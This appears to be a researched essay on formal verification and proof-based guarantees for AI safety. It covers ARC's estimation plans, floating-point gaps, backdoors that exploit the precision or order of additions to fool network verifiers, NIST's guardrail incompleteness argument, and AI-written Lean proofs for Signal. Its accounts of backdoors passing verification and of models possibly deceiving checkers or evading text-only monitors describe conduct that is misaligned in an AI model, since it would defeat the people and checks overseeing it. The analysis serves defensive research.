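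The hope is to train models against failures that testing never finds. If a dangerous event is so rare that it never occurs during training, ordinary training does nothing to prevent it. An estimate based on the weights could still reveal the danger, and training could then reduce it. ARC hopes this would also catch a model that behaves well on every training input but would act differently later. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to detect structure as it forms during training, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure, and train the model to lower that estimate.

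Training that pushes an estimate down may also favour weights for which the estimate is too low. A sound upper bound doesn't have this weakness. ARC's plan therefore depends on explanations that continue to account for everything training adds to the network.

In June 2026, ARC launched a contest for better methods. The first task, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026), uses random networks with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. At that depth, the most detailed versions of ARC's own method had performed worse than sampling. ARC promised at least $100,000 in prizes for later rounds.

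### The search for complete explanations

ARC's explanations don't have to make sense to humans and may be as large as the network. Compact proofs have so far relied on people working out what a network does, and two of the leading teams in that field have changed direction.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. The team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only their text may miss more. The team wants monitors that also inspect a model's internal activity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had already described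 a similar change at Google DeepMind.

Nick Cammarata has not given up on detailed explanations. In his October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis. He thinks many neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts largely because tools were weak and early networks had fixable design problems. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. With modern AI tools, he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly sampled neurons.

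Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture even if researchers understand part of what each neuron does. A neuron that detects pointed objects might do something quite different when combined with another neuron.

This objection matters more for proofs than for monitoring, because a monitor can be useful even if it catches only some problems, while a compact proof has to assign a worst-case value to everything the explanation omits. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so if the sample is representative, about 92,000 of them have no single main meaning. Even for the others, a label such as "pointed objects" doesn't limit the neuron's value on every input. The proof would have to get those limits from another method, such as interval or linear bounds, which become loose over many layers.

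Anthropic and Google DeepMind are working on partial explanations, so compact proofs for large models will probably depend on automated methods to supply the rest. AI tools like those Cammarata used may make explanations much easier to produce. But these tools alone would not stop errors from accumulating, which happened even in a one-layer network whose algorithm the researchers understood well.

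## Where a proof about the model can fail for the deployed system

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. A bound that is correct for the exact network may therefore be false for the deployed one.

### Rounding and the order of operations

Because computers round, the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2^53 gives 2^53 again, because the next number the computer can store is 2^53 + 2. Calculated from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 is therefore 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 is 1. With 32-bit numbers, this happens at 2^24, or about 17 million. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add the parts in parallel, so the order can vary with the hardware, the software library and how many images the network processes at once.

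The differences are usually tiny, but a verifier may prove a property that holds by an even smaller margin. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs on which a complete verifier's claim that a trained network was robust was wrong. They also built networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

Rounding errors in the verifier can also make a proof wrong. Some complete verifiers solve part of the problem with an optimisation program, which can miss a violation because of these errors. In 2021, Dániel Zombori and others used this flaw to build a network with hidden misbehaviour that such a verifier certified as robust.

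Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier's correct proof about the real-number network can also fail for the deployed network. They planted backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. Each backdoor contains a sum whose result depends on the precision or order of the additions, and certain results make the network give wrong answers. One of the altered networks labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in some settings and 0.11% in others. In PyTorch on a GPU, it failed when given one image at a time but worked when given images in batches of ten.

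Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations. All ten configurations missed the backdoor that responds to precision and the hardest of the three that respond to order, although the latter never became active in the eight settings the researchers tried. All ten caught the easiest of those three.

An attacker has to design such a network and know something about the machine that will run it, so these results aren't evidence that ordinary networks often fail this way. They matter most to a company that verifies a network somebody else supplied.

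### Bounds that include rounding

If the deployed network always adds numbers in the same known order, the verifier can add them in that order too, using the same precision and rounding rules. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed this way contain the deployed output. If the order varies, bounds computed for one order may not contain the output, and they suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard.

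A looser bound avoids the search. Numerical analysts have long known that if the hardware rounds every addition to the nearest number it can store, the sum of n numbers is off by at most

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

whatever the order. Here u is 2^−53 for 64-bit numbers and 2^−24 for 32-bit ones. For 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, the limit is about 4, so a range of that width around the exact answer, 1, also contains the wrong answer, 0. A verifier that widened its ranges like this would not miss a backdoor built on that sum. For an ordinary neuron that adds 1,000 terms whose sizes total 100, the 32-bit limit is about 0.006. Rounding in the multiplications adds a little more, and the extra widths build up from layer to layer.

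Developers can also switch to fixed-point arithmetic. Fixed-point numbers are whole multiples of one small unit, so adding them in any order gives the exact sum unless a total becomes too large to store. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error is limited and a verifier can account for it.

### Catching a faulty verifier

The verifier itself can also have bugs. Proofs that a separate program can check, such as those Marabou produces, help guard against them. The checker can use exact arithmetic, so rounding inside the verifier no longer matters. But such a proof is still about the real-number network, and the checker would accept a correct proof about one of the backdoored networks.

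A false proof is hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In 2025, Xingjian Zhou and others built a benchmark from networks they had trained to contain counterexamples that the usual attacks miss. A verifier that reports "holds" on one of these problems must be wrong, and the benchmark exposed bugs in leading verifiers. The 3-SAT problems in the annual contest serve the same purpose, though neither benchmark can prove that a verifier is sound.

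### Proving the wrong property

A correct proof about the deployed network may still cover the wrong property. For example, at 17.5 °C the invented heater is robust to reading errors of up to half a degree because it stays off throughout that range, when it should be on.

A proof also covers only a specified set of inputs. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to about 0.03. Shifting the photo sideways by one pixel can exceed that limit, because a black pixel at the edge of an object can turn white, a change of 1. Proofs for 10,000 test photos therefore cover only small changes to each pixel of those photos, and a new photo will almost certainly fall outside every covered set.

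For the heater, an engineer can state a better property than robustness, such as "on at every temperature below 18.5 °C", and check it for all readings. Researchers use robustness for photos because nobody has a formula for which pixels show a cat. Open-ended language has the same difficulty, since no formula defines which requests are harmful.

### The NIST result on guardrails

Companies add filters and rules, called guardrails, to language models to block harmful requests. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) gives a proof that, in Vassilev's reading, rules out a complete set of guardrails. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Vassilev works, the proof implies that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

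The first theorem assumes that prompts can have any length and that computing power is unlimited. A policy forbids some prompts, and there are infinitely many of these because adding harmless text to a forbidden prompt gives a longer one. A checker confirms a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof that the checker can verify. Vassilev then adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, using this statement about a forbidden prompt x:

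"Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement that no such program outputs x is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts x. If the checker could confirm the statement for one of them, a program could try all forbidden prompts and all proofs in turn until the checker confirmed it for some x, then output that x. The program's length is fixed apart from the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits (20 bits for n = 1,000,000). If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n bits but outputs x, so the checker has confirmed a false statement. The checker can therefore never confirm the statement for any forbidden prompt.

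This argument doesn't show that some harmful prompt gets past every guardrail. The statement that the checker cannot confirm is about the length of programs, and a guardrail can block x without that information. For example, the theorem applies to a guardrail that rejects every prompt, but no prompt gets past it. A bank's chatbot that accepts only fifty fixed questions also lets no harmful prompt through.

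Vassilev also gives a theorem for real models, which accept prompts of limited length. In one of the proof's two cases, short programs can produce every forbidden prompt, so the statement is false for all of them, and the proof relies only on the checker failing to confirm a false statement. Because the number of prompts is finite, a complete list of the forbidden ones also exists in principle, but, as Vassilev points out, there are too many possible prompts for any organisation to go through.

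The practical conclusion may still be right for chatbots that have to be useful. Vassilev gives the example of the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A guardrail that allows the request may help the thief, but blocking it would also deny the historian and the student an answer. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) proposes, as a hypothesis, that reducing the remaining risk always makes a system less useful. Vassilev's theorems contain no condition about usefulness, so they neither prove nor refute this hypothesis. New attacks keep appearing, which is reason enough to follow his advice to keep searching for them, update the guardrails and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

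Guarantees that don't depend on the meaning of a text are unaffected. A shield can still limit how many emails an agent sends and to whom, whatever prompt the agent receives. Robustness proofs for a small set of inputs also remain valid, as do probability intervals for a particular prompt. *PerMIT* (2026) describes another example, a memory system for AI agents with theorems checked in Lean. One theorem compares two runs that start from the same approved memory but face different attacks. If the transcripts meet a certain condition, both runs have the same logged actions, replies and protected memory, whatever strategy the agent follows. The Lean proofs cover the single-user version. They don't cover the probability bounds or the version in which several parties share memory.

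### The case for an explicit world model

Most safety requirements concern what happens outside the computer, so proving that a system meets them also requires a model of the outside world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes an approach with three parts: a world model that describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that model.

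Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. They therefore want developers whose systems exceed some level of risk or capability to show that those systems meet standards at least as strict. Unlike tests, a proof can cover every situation in the model.

The approach also requires little trust in the AI. A powerful model can propose both a plan and a proof that the plan is safe, and a small program can check the proof. If the proof is wrong, the program rejects it, whether the model made a mistake or tried to deceive its users. People can then concentrate on the specification and the assumptions, which are written down for anyone to dispute. There is also some practical evidence from ordinary software. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, cites a US military research programme in which formally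 verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). When it began in 2024, it aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks it. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it stopped the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for this purpose because it expected general models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, who has since succeeded David Dalrymple as director, writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely.

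ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme now builds open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs. According to its web page, the programme has cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. It made these changes because of the speed of AI progress and the politics around it, so they aren't evidence that the original idea was wrong. But the most ambitious part of that idea, a powerful AI acting in the physical world under a proved limit on harm, remains largely untested.

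### People, biology and adversaries

Critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that the most worrying threats involve systems far too complex to model. Proving that a chatbot will never talk a customer into a ruinous investment would require knowing how that customer reacts to every possible text, and proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a model of its effects in every patient.

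Adversaries are even harder to guard against, because they look for whatever the model leaves out. The digit network's backdoors exploited the order of additions, which the verifiers' models did not include.

A simple inequality expresses the problem. Suppose a proof limits the probability of failure to p if the model is right, and let q be the probability that the model is wrong in some way that matters. The total probability of failure is then at most

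p + q.

If p is one in a million and q is 1%, the total bound is about 1%. More work on the proof can lower p but not q, and q usually comes from someone's judgment.

One reply is to make the model conservative, so that it allows everything people might do and doesn't have to predict what they will do. Ambiguity sets play the same role for uncertain transition probabilities. Suppose a delivery robot needs one second and one metre to stop, and its model lets pedestrians move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 4 metres, it will stop before anyone can touch it. But on a crowded pavement, it would never move. A chatbot's model would have to allow every reaction to every text, including harmful reactions, so its bound would be vacuous.

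Another reply is to monitor the assumptions. Ammann proposes checking, as a system runs, whether new observations fit the model. The invented room should cool by at most 0.5 °C between readings. If it cools from 20 to 19 °C, an assumption has failed, perhaps because a window is open, and a backup controller can turn the heater on. But if an open window cools the room from 19 to 17.5 °C between two readings, the alarm comes too late. Monitoring therefore works only if the first sign of trouble comes before the damage and a safe fallback exists.

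Defenders can also restrict the claim to narrow domains, where q is small. Engineers understand processors and motors much better than they understand crowds. For climate models and epidemiology, Ammann herself suggests the aim may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". This concedes much of the critics' point, because a consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about how the disease spreads.

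The critics' argument is therefore strong against guarantees for a general assistant that can talk to anyone about anything, but much weaker against guarantees for a robot's braking or a program's memory use, where the assumptions are few and engineers can check them by measurement.

### Proofs written by AI agents

Until recently, the labour of writing proofs was another obstacle, even in narrow domains. In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a large reduction in that labour. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced that AI agents had proved the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to machine instructions. The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), and human experts reviewed every specification.

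According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the agents first described in Lean how an Arm processor and a Linux process behave. They then helped to specify the cryptography and wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean to check the reasoning behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connect the protocol to the compiled program. The summary of DeepMind's own announcement gives a total of only "over three million" lines. The connecting proofs serve the same purpose as the matching-steps argument, with the compiled program as the concrete system and the specification as the abstract model.

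Other projects report similar savings. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes agents that produced 125,000 lines of proof for cryptographic code, for an estimated few dollars per line of code. Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, reports that Ilya Sergey verified part of a programming language for financial contracts in 27 working days with an AI model's help, compared with an estimated five to six months without it. The model handled routine cases and repairs, but a human still had to come up with new proof strategies.

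This makes it more practical to prove that a controller's code matches its abstract model, and to repeat the proof whenever the code changes. The proof for Signal covers the compiled program, so it closes a gap like the one between a network's mathematical description and the network in use. Doing the same for a large network would be harder, because the order of additions on a graphics processor can vary from run to run.

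Agents may also find better abstractions and certificates than people do. But they cannot prove a false bound, and a bound from a coarse model stays loose however easy it is to prove. Exact network verification also remains exponential in the worst case.

The Signal proof also depends on things that Lean did not check. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description must be correct for the result to mean what it should. That is one line for every 250 lines of proof, so experts can realistically read them all. Clubic's *Et si l'IA pouvait prouver qu'un logiciel est sécurisé ?* adds that the researchers assumed some cryptographic functions were secure without checking their code, and that the proofs do not cover group chats. If someone broke one of those functions, messages might become readable even though the proof remained valid.

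DeepMind tested the specification by putting two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases, the agents proved that the faulty version was insecure. A specification too weak to exclude those bugs would have failed this test, but two bugs are too few to show much about what else it might leave out. Writing a model formally can also expose mistakes, and *PerMIT* lists corrections to its specification that were found this way. Both checks help with contradictions and known faults, but finding out whether a processor behaves differently from its description requires testing real chips.

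Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri of DeepMind told Wired that AI should not write both the goals and the proofs, because it would then be taking an exam it had set itself. The same concern applies when an AI writes the world model. An agent could write detailed equations for how patients respond to a drug and use them to prove that a dose is safe, but doctors would still need a clinical trial to find out whether the equations were true.
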